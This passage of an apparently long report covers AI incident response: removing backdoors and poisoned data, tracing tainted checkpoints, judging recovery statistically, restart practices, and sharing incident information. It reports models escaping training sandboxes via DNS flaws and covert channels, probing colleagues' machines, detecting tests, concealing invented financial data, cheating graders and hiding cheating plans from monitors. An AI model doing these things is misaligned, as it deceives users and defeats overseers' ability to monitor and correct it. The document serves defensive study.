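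Clean training also worked slowly in an experiment by Souly and colleagues. They planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate at which the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into training, but they had too few cases to explain why.

#### Unlearning one backdoor to remove others

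Unlearning means training a model to stop showing a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge. It is fairly straightforward for a known backdoor, because the developer can train the model on examples of the trigger followed by normal text. It is harder when nobody has found the backdoor.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor affects others, using six models and eight backdoors. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time, and this sometimes suppressed other backdoors too. In one model with 8 billion parameters, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. But backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Training that model on clean text alone for an equally short period had no effect on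 any of its backdoors, so the suppression came from the trigger examples.

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a defence. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on agents, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the training to ignore the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

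This result is promising, but it has several weaknesses. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers had planted two to four backdoors together, the defender's planting step erased only about 36% of them. Sometimes the original trigger survived and set off the defender's planted action instead, so that action should be harmless. In the example where the researchers examined a treated model's internals, traces of the original trigger remained in the intermediate layers even though the model's answers were normal again. Nobody knows whether later training could revive a behaviour from such traces.

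Unlearning knowledge raises a similar problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that, among other things, trains a model to do badly on questions about offensive hacking. It reports much lower scores on those questions with little loss of general ability. But a model that does badly on test questions may still hold some of the knowledge, and someone might get at it another way.

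#### Cutting it out

The closest equivalent to deleting malware would be to find and switch off the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. Bouger and colleagues describe earlier research in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier words, suppressed a triggered behaviour. In another family of models, however, the heads that responded to a language-switching trigger largely overlapped with those that normally determine the output language, so removing them could damage ordinary answers. Researchers also usually know the trigger because they planted it.

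#### Knowing whether it worked

Not knowing the trigger is also the main obstacle to checking whether any of these methods worked. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to verify eradication by trying to reproduce the attack. This is good advice if they know the trigger, but otherwise ordinary prompts may reveal nothing, as with a planted memory. Guessing a similar phrase may not help either, since the models that Souly and colleagues tested with such phrases mostly behaved normally.

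Replacing the model with a clean copy is therefore much better for an incident team than trying to train the behaviour out. Retraining and unlearning are worth considering when no clean copy exists or a replacement will take months. The team should then assume that some of the behaviour remains, and keep the model away from credentials and tools that would make it dangerous.

### Tracing poison through a family of models

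To replace a model, the developer has to know which copies are clean. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints during pretraining, and poisoned documents enter the data between checkpoints 6 and 7. The developer then fine-tunes model A from checkpoint 5, B from checkpoint 8 and C from checkpoint 10. It also distills a smaller model, D, from C by training D to imitate C's answers.

| Artifact | Status | What to do |
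|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1–6 | Clean | Keep; restart from 6 |
| Checkpoints 7–10 | Tainted | Withdraw; repeat the training on cleaned data |
| Fine-tune A, from checkpoint 5 | Clean, if its own data is | Keep |
| Fine-tune B, from checkpoint 8 | Tainted | Repeat from the new checkpoint 8 |
| Fine-tune C, from checkpoint 10 | Tainted | Repeat from the new checkpoint 10 |
| Distilled model D, from C | Suspect | Repeat from the new C, with new answers |

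Checkpoint 6 is the last clean one. Restarting from it means repeating four of the ten stages, or 40% of the pretraining, before starting on the fine-tunes. Before restarting, the company has to remove the poisoned documents and block their source, or the new checkpoint 7 will be as bad as the old one. It should also search A's fine-tuning data for the same documents, because they could poison the model again even if it starts from a clean checkpoint.

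Model D is a less certain case. It contains none of C's weights and learned only from C's answers. If none of those answers showed the planted behaviour, D may never have learned it. But Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoned material collected by a teacher model led its student to learn a backdoor that leaked data, so distillation does not guarantee safety. If the company kept C's answers, it could search them for the planted behaviour. Otherwise it should remake D, which is probably the cheapest model in the family to train.

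#### If nobody knows when the poison entered

If the company knows only that the poison came from a data supplier it started using after checkpoint 3, then checkpoint 3 is the last one it can trust. It has to repeat 70% of the pretraining, and fine-tune A is also suspect because it came from checkpoint 5. If the company can't tell when the poison entered training, it can't trust any checkpoint, and the only sure remedy is to clean the data and restart pretraining from the beginning.

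If the company has found the trigger, it can test all ten checkpoints, but a checkpoint trained on poisoned data may still pass, because a model may need many poisoned documents before it misbehaves. In the charts that Anthropic published for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began only after roughly 100 to 125 of them. If the company's model behaved the same way and was trained on 50 poisoned documents in each stage after checkpoint 6, the total would be 50 by checkpoint 7, 100 by checkpoint 8 and 150 by checkpoint 9. Checkpoints 7 and 8 might both pass the test, and a team that restarted from 8 would be building on a model already trained on 100 poisoned documents.

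The earliest checkpoint that fails gives the latest possible date for the poison, which may have entered training well before then. Finding the poisoned documents is a much more reliable way to date it, as long as the company recorded when training used them.

If the trigger is unknown as well, testing can't show when the poisoning happened. The company then has to weigh the cost of starting again against the chance that the behaviour remains and the harm it could do. It might keep using a model that only drafts marketing copy, under closer monitoring, but it should stop using one that can read customers' passwords.

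### Where provenance records stop

AI bills of materials and signatures would help the company find B, C and D, but they cover only finished models and whole datasets. To identify which documents the model was trained on between the two checkpoints in the example, the company needs its own records of the exact version of the data, the order in which it was used in training and the time of each checkpoint. Open-source tools such as DVC, which keeps versions of datasets, and MLflow, which logs training runs, can store much of this, but only if engineers set them up before training.

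To restart training from a checkpoint under the original conditions, a developer needs the saved weights, the training code and the optimiser state, which is the information that the training software carries from one step to the next. The research group EleutherAI provides all three for its Pythia models, and Souly and colleagues resumed training one of them from its halfway point. A company that saved only the weights could still continue from checkpoint 6, but the conditions would differ from those of the original run.

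An organisation's records also tend to cover only its own work. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor built from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Kimi K2.5 were poisoned, which nobody has suggested, Cursor's records of its own training couldn't show when the poison entered or which earlier checkpoint was clean. Cursor would have to ask Kimi's developer for that information, or for a clean model to start from.

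## Deciding that an AI system has recovered

Once responders have replaced a faulty model or deleted a bad document, the team has to decide whether to close the incident. That means judging how the system behaves now and whether the controls around it would catch another failure. The team can't rely on comparing the system with a clean copy, the way it could with a hacked file server, because earlier versions may have had the same fault without anyone noticing.

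### What a test with no failures can show

The obvious evidence that an AI system has recovered is a long test with no failures. If the system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n.

An unreliable system can pass such a test by luck. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

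(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a team that sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were that high or higher, at least 95% of tests of n trials would have found a failure.

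After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the retailer's assistant, which has 300 refund conversations a day, would make about two false promises a week. A provider that handles ten million requests a day could have 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to 100 a day, it would need 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take people 5,000 hours to check at a minute each.

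The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team runs 30 prompts 100 times each. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the team has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit is 10%.

Repeating a failed test until the system passes is another mistake. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the team retests after changes that have no effect, the system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The team should set the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. One failure need not rule out a restart, since one failure in 3,000 trials gives an upper limit of about 0.16% on the failure rate, which may still be acceptable.

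The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. A tester who read only the final answer might have counted the trial as clean. If testers notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean trials doubles to 0.2%.

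### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests that come late in very long conversations, and such requests make up 2% of the provider's ten million daily requests. The model would fail 10,000 times a day, but a test of short questions would never detect these failures, however many trials it included.

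OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that, during limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. That was a sensible response, but tests built from past failures may also miss the next new kind of failure.

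The evidence is weaker still if the model can detect tests. Suppose it detects 90% of the 3,000 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 100,000 failures a day for the provider. Even this limit assumes that the 300 undetected trials are typical of real use.

OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking is useful, but it could undercount because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

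### The Key Practices on restarting

In their October 2026 Key Practices, NIST, NSA and CISA rely on several kinds of evidence besides testing the model. According to National Law Review, before operators restart agents after a control incident, they should:

- rebuild from verified baselines, including the weights, harness code, tool settings and container images (saved copies of the software environment)
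- patch or report the vulnerabilities that the agent exploited
- check that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- document the decision to restart and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the repairs, and prepare an after-action report.

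Monitors and shutdown mechanisms are the easiest to check, because an engineer can trigger an alarm or stop a test agent and see what happens. A verified baseline is more useful for the harness than for the weights, because engineers can read the harness's code to look for the flaw.

A team can replay an incident by running the recorded actions past the new monitors, which shows whether the monitors would now flag that exact sequence. It can also put the agent back in the same situation, where it may act differently. OpenAI used the second method on a small set of situations in which its long-running model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

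In one of the missed cases, the model had no good reason to log in to other machines assigned to its user or to try, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines, but it did both. The outcome was harmless, but a stricter reviewer might reasonably have rated the attempt on other employees' machines as more serious. Small sets of incidents also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a team replayed 20 incidents and its new controls caught all of them, the controls could still miss about 15% of similar ones.

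A replay also tests only a known route. When OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July after blocking one flaw, the agents found another way to the internet by the next morning.

The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want operators to resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, and to have independent auditors assess their controls. This makes senior leaders responsible for the decision, but they also bear the commercial cost of delay, and the agencies let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Lawyers writing in National Law Review suggest preparing after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the reports. That could also make it harder for outsiders to check whether an operator had good reasons to restart.

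### Training-safe recovery

When an incident happens during training, the model may learn from both the incident and the response. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", a procedure that neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.

A team can accidentally reinforce the behaviour that caused an incident. If an agent escaped from its sandbox, found the answers to its task and received full marks, training may already have strengthened whatever led it to do so. Repairing the sandbox and continuing from the latest checkpoint would leave that change in the weights. It would be safer to return to a checkpoint from before the agent received the reward and exclude the affected attempts from later training.

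Punishing the behaviour can also backfire. Suppose a grader, the program that scores the model's attempts, catches 80% of cheating and gives it no marks. The other 20% still gets full marks, so training reinforces the kinds of cheating that the grader misses. Cheating may become rarer but harder to find. If the grader also reads the model's written reasoning and marks down any plan to cheat, the model can improve its score by leaving the plan out.

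In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI recommends cleaning up training data and penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, but advises against letting automated graders see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes one incentive to conceal that intention, though a model can still learn to cheat in ways that its actions don't reveal.

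If alerts fall after a restart, the model may be misbehaving less or hiding its misbehaviour better. To help tell which, a team could keep one monitor whose alerts never affect the model's scores, and have people review a random sample of the model's work. Neither check would catch misbehaviour that leaves no visible sign.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

#### August

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then decided case by case which research could resume.

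OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach its Critical level of hacking ability. Staff used the pause to strengthen the research environments, attack them in tests and extend the monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

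On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. Many Astra workloads were also still paused and could not resume until they met the new security requirements.

The security requirements were fairly concrete. Software that runs model-written code needed stronger isolation, and breaking into a single service was no longer supposed to be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring had to cover all training and evaluation in which the more capable models had access to tools, and was estimated to need about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI was much vaguer about alignment. It required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" but didn't specify how much evidence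 would be enough. OpenAI later promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds it can't sufficiently safeguard, which also leaves the company to set the threshold.

#### September

OpenAI had resumed training frontier models by 20 September, when one of them got out of its "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web in which models can practise browsing. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. The model used this to reach another company's chatbot, and OpenAI paused frontier training again.

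OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and a hidden way to communicate through a processor's cache. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Almost every one of those services had weaknesses that gave the agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

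The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's main finding, that the tests had revealed no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This is a weaker standard than finding no route at all, because it allows for a route that takes some effort and for an easy one that the monitors would notice. It therefore depends on the monitors working and on someone responding quickly.

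Evaluators also can't use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from this result, because agents looking for weaknesses don't sample possible attacks at random. A more capable model might find an attack that they all missed. OpenAI has at least planned for this by reserving computing power for continuous testing.

The monitors may also have weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, had reviewed OpenAI's systems in a pilot earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they disclosed the findings on 22 October, three weeks after the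 restart.

#### Safety cases and the position in November

OpenAI now describes such decisions in terms of safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases suit restart decisions because their writers have to state the assumptions behind a test that found no problems, such as that the prompts resemble real use. Reviewers can then challenge those assumptions.

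On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 23 October, the company was referring to "the safety cases we use" to decide whether training can proceed. The documents may well be useful, but the change in wording isn't evidence that they had become full safety cases.

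As of 18 November, OpenAI's policy was to train frontier models without live internet access and to require a safety review before each new stage of development or release. It was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so judgment remains with OpenAI and its parent foundation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI hasn't explained what improvements would justify restoring internet access.

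### An outside decision on Anthropic's model

Anthropic also halted and later resumed some evaluations and training environments in 2026. The return of its Fable 5 model is a more useful example for considering who should decide that a system has recovered, because Anthropic couldn't restore full access until the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions.

The main published evidence was that a new filter blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That is more specific than OpenAI's grounds for restarting, but it covers only one technique, and the figure came from Anthropic. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With outside approval, the company no longer decides alone, but the approving body still needs its own way to check the evidence.

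### Criteria for closing an incident

The Key Practices and the 2026 restarts suggest the following criteria. No published standard combines them in this form.

| Criterion | Can a team meet it today? |
|---|---|
| Responders know the cause and have replaced the faulty part with a version that doesn't contain it | Often for prompts, documents and harness code; only sometimes for weights |
| Monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and catch a replay of the incident | Yes, for the routes that people have thought to test |
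| New tests put the failure rate below a limit set in advance for the system's traffic | Yes, for requests like those in the test, unless the limit is extremely low |
| The failure rate stays below that limit in real use | Only after a partial restart |
| Someone who didn't build the fix has checked it, and a named person has accepted the residual risk in writing | Yes |
| The weights no longer contain the fault, even for triggers that nobody knows | No present method can show this |
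| The model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test | No present method can show this |
| The recovery hasn't made the behaviour harder to detect | No present method can show this |

A partial restart gives the team evidence from real requests while limiting the harm. The provider could send 1% of its ten million daily requests to the repaired model and have people check a random 3,000 of them. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, about 100 requests a day would go wrong during this trial, compared with 10,000 after a full restart. A trial like this is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but not for an agent that might break into a hospital's network, because even one such failure would be unacceptable.

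For the three criteria that no method can meet, the team needs restrictions that still work if the model misbehaves. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training is one example, although its tests showed that such a barrier needs constant checking. The retailer could have staff approve every refund for as long as it doubts the model. It could then close the incident with that restriction in place if the closing record names the person responsible for the restriction, the date of the next review and the events that would reopen the case. A new model version should be one of those events, because the earlier tests did not cover it.

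## Sharing information about AI threats and incidents

After an incident, security teams often tell other organisations what they found, so that the same attacker can't use the same method again. They exchange web addresses, file hashes and descriptions of attackers' techniques, and have built formats, databases and membership bodies to share this information. AI responders can use these channels too, but much of what they need to share is how a model behaved, which is harder to describe in a form that others can act on.

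### Why a prompt makes a poor indicator

Suppose a bank finds malware on a server and sends the file's hash to other banks. Their software can block every identical copy within minutes, without anyone having to understand what the malware does. The hash also reveals nothing about the first bank's customers and is no use to a criminal.

Suppose a customer gets a refund from the retailer's assistant by claiming to be a manager testing the payment system. The retailer could share a hash of his message, but it would match only those exact words, so it would miss someone who claimed to be an auditor or wrote in Spanish.

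Changing one byte of a malicious file also gives it a new hash, so the contrast isn't absolute. Security teams already treat hashes as short-lived and also share information about attackers' methods. But rewording a prompt takes no technical skill, and a language model can produce hundreds of versions.

A fault without an attacker is even harder to describe to others. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes that AI systems' behaviour is closely tied to their data, their model components and the setting where people use them. If the retailer's assistant misreads the refund policy in one of every fifty conversations, the cause may be a combination of one model version, one system prompt and one page layout. Another shop renting the same model may never have the problem, and it has nothing to block.

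The other shop can still test for the fault if the retailer shares the model version, the type of question and the failure rate. It can ask its own assistant 150 similar questions. If it sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the retailer's 2%.

### MITRE ATLAS

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques, and built the first version with Microsoft and others. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* dates that version to 2020. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. ATLAS also includes case studies and defences against particular techniques, which it calls mitigations.

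MITRE ATLAS has grown quickly. The September 2025 edition had 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By February 2026 it had 140 techniques and sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The training organisation EC-Council gives a later count of 16 tactics, 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. Much of the new material concerns agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has produced a first "Rapid Response Report" on an emerging incident.

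Some of the 57 ATLAS case studies come from realistic red-team exercises rather than incidents, according to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* by Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), who worked on ATLAS. CyberDefenders, however, describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems.

#### One case, step by step

Colter and colleagues describe ShadowRay, an attack on users of Ray, software that spreads AI computing work across many machines. Ray's Jobs API, the interface for submitting work, didn't check whether a user had permission. Security scans left this gap out because people still disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used this gap to steal information and computing power. Colter and colleagues give an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time.

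They tell the story in prose. The table maps it to tactics and techniques like those in ATT&CK and ATLAS, but the mapping is illustrative and isn't MITRE's.

| Tactic and technique | What the attackers did | What another organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access: exploiting an exposed application | Reached the Jobs API, which had no authorisation check | Find out whether outsiders can reach its own Jobs API |
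| Execution: running code through that application | Started jobs of their choice on other people's machines | Search job records for work that nobody recognises |
| Exfiltration: copying data out | Stole sensitive information | Replace exposed passwords and keys; review outgoing traffic |
| Impact: hijacking resources | Mined cryptocurrency | Look for unexplained computing costs |

This is very useful to other Ray users, arguably more so than a vulnerability scan, since the scans had missed the flaw. But the case involves badly protected software that happened to run AI, and none of the steps depends on what a model learned.

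Two of the techniques MITRE added in the same update depend on a model's behaviour. In "Discover LLM Hallucinations", an attacker looks for things a language model tends to invent, such as the name of a software package that doesn't exist. In "Publish Hallucinated Entities", the attacker creates a real, malicious package with that name and waits for programmers to install it on the model's advice. Defenders can share and block the package name as they would a malicious web address, so some failures of model behaviour do produce an ordinary indicator.

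ATLAS has no obvious place for the assistant that misreads a correct refund page, since the catalogue is about what attackers do.

#### The incident-sharing scheme

MITRE (2024) announced its AI Incident Sharing scheme as a protected way to share information about "attacks or accidents" involving AI. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group, whose members receive anonymised data about other incidents. IT Brew (2024) describes this as an exchange, but according to MITRE, submitting an incident doesn't guarantee membership.

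Colter and colleagues list four kinds of information that can help other defenders: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. MITRE based the record on STIX 2.1, a standard format that security software can already read, which should make the reports easy to share. For a malfunction, though, the entry about the attacker would be blank, and the recipient would mostly want the failing input and the failure rate, which aren't on the list.

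It is unclear how much companies use the scheme. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the MITRE centre behind it, planned to speed up the sharing of anonymised reports. Cunningham and Dotter, describing the work that followed, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, but do not say how many incidents were submitted or shared.

### ISACs, and the one that AI doesn't have yet

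An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which organisations in one sector warn each other about threats. For example, a bank can report a new kind of phishing to its ISAC, whose analysts compare it with other reports and alert the members. In 2026, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other US communications companies founded C2 ISAC, with a board made up of their security chiefs. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) says they wanted to overcome blind spots in each company's own defences.

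The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC. It gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. There is no public sign that it has opened since.

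Whether AI needs its own ISAC is debatable. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the IT industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing ones. IT-ISAC has an interest in that answer, but it is probably right for most deployers. A hospital whose diagnostic assistant fails can learn more from other hospitals with the same product than from a bank with a chatbot. The case is weaker for model providers, because one provider's fault can affect every sector at once, and no sector's ISAC would see all of it.

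The US government launched an AI clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026, but it handles flaws in ordinary software, not reports of model behavior such as encouraging delusions. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, AI models have become very good at finding these flaws, and the clearinghouse helps companies and agencies confirm, rank and fix them without duplicating work. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes it similarly.

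### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers of the most capable models have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits to three subjects:

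- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, such as likely attackers and their methods
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, advanced hacking and model autonomy.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing incident response plans, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams who can fix the problem and spares them many irrelevant reports.

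That is a reasonable choice for jailbreaks, but it is unclear where other failures fit. An agent that escapes from its sandbox could come under model autonomy. A sycophantic update might count as a weakness that compromises a model's "intended functionality", but all the examples the Forum gives under that heading are attacks. Deployers such as the retailer can't take part, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

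The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them improve their models. It gives no numbers and no example of an incident that the exchange shortened or prevented. The online forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full information-sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how members would enforce it.

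The best outside evidence that the channel works concerns distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to help detect rivals, especially in China, that distill their models in violation of their terms of service, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. This shows that competitors can exchange information about misuse of their models, but they all lose money to distillation, so they had a shared reason to cooperate. By contrast, a company that reports its own model's bad behaviour may be helping its competitors.

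### Reporting to the government

CISA's playbook gives companies a voluntary way to share information through the JCDC, which the agency can then use to warn others. This channel is mainly for security information.

The October 2026 Key Practices set out how operators should report agents that exceed their limits. Operators should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily send AI-specific information about control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and NSA and, where appropriate, publish details as early as feasible, The Vanguard USA reports. If an agent broke into another company's server, the operator might have to report the break-in to CISA, but could choose whether to tell NIST and NSA how the agent got past its controls. Congress is considering a bill that would require the Pentagon's large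 AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

Near-misses are worth including because they show which controls are weak before anyone is harmed. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks they should be shared through voluntary channels, and warns that too broad a duty to report would make serious cases harder to notice and lead companies to share less. Its members have an interest in a narrower duty, since they would have to file the reports.

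Turri instead proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight, so that investigators get first-hand accounts they can check. She also suggests a reporting channel that removes names, so that engineers could describe failures without fear of punishment. The two are compatible, and aviation already has versions of both. But the practices for agents are only weeks old, so it is too early to say whether operators will use the voluntary route.

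### What responders could usefully exchange

Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. A format for AI would need to include several kinds of information besides the usual addresses and hashes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Item | Example | What the recipient can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
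| Transcript | The full conversation that led to a false refund | Work out the method; turn it into tests | Contains personal data, and sometimes a working attack |
| Behavioural signature | An agent meets several refusals, then installs a package and contacts an unapproved address | Search its own logs for the same sequence | Honest work can look similar |
| Affected version | One dated model version, with the settings and the failure rate | Check its inventory; test; switch version | Only the provider may know the full range |
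| Near-miss | A gateway that left a test agent one step from the internet | Inspect its own gateway | Embarrassing, and easy to keep quiet |

A behavioural signature is the closest equivalent to an indicator of compromise, since software can look for it. It should also stay useful for longer than a prompt, because an attacker can reword a request more easily than they can avoid the steps that follow it. The AI system's version is the simplest item to share and perhaps the most neglected. A warning that "the assistant gives wrong answers" is close to useless without it.

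A plain description of an incident can also help other developers find similar ones. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its old test records, where it found three break-ins. Anthropic could not have found them with a list of hashes, since they involved different models and different victims. It needed to know only what kind of event to look for, which it learned from a public statement that smaller developers could also have used.

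Information can also fail to travel within one company, as it did at OpenAI with the agents' message board.

### Why organisations hold back

#### Privacy

Transcripts often contain customers' names, addresses and health details. Removing these details protects customers but can also remove evidence of what caused the failure. If someone hid an instruction in the address field of an order, a tool that blanks out addresses would also delete the attack. A safer method is to reproduce the failure with invented customer details and share that version, although a rare fault may not reappear.

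#### Misuse

Telling people about a jailbreak can teach them to use it. In its early work, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published, and this kind of private warning gives defenders time to prepare. However, some jailbreaks are already public. Colter and colleagues mention an X user, Pliny the Prompter, who repeatedly demonstrates jailbreaks of the latest models and keeps a public collection of them. Deployers are the main ones harmed if a method in that collection is withheld from them.

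#### Liability

A company that describes its own failure may create evidence for a lawsuit against it. In US cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that companies sharing "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" are protected from some kinds of liability, including under antitrust law, and keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for what they share. The shared information is also exempt from freedom of information laws.

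A malicious package name fits those terms easily, and a jailbreak may fit them too. An account of a model that misread a refund policy probably doesn't, because it describes no security threat. Legal protection may therefore be weakest for sharing information about the failures that AI responders have the least experience with.

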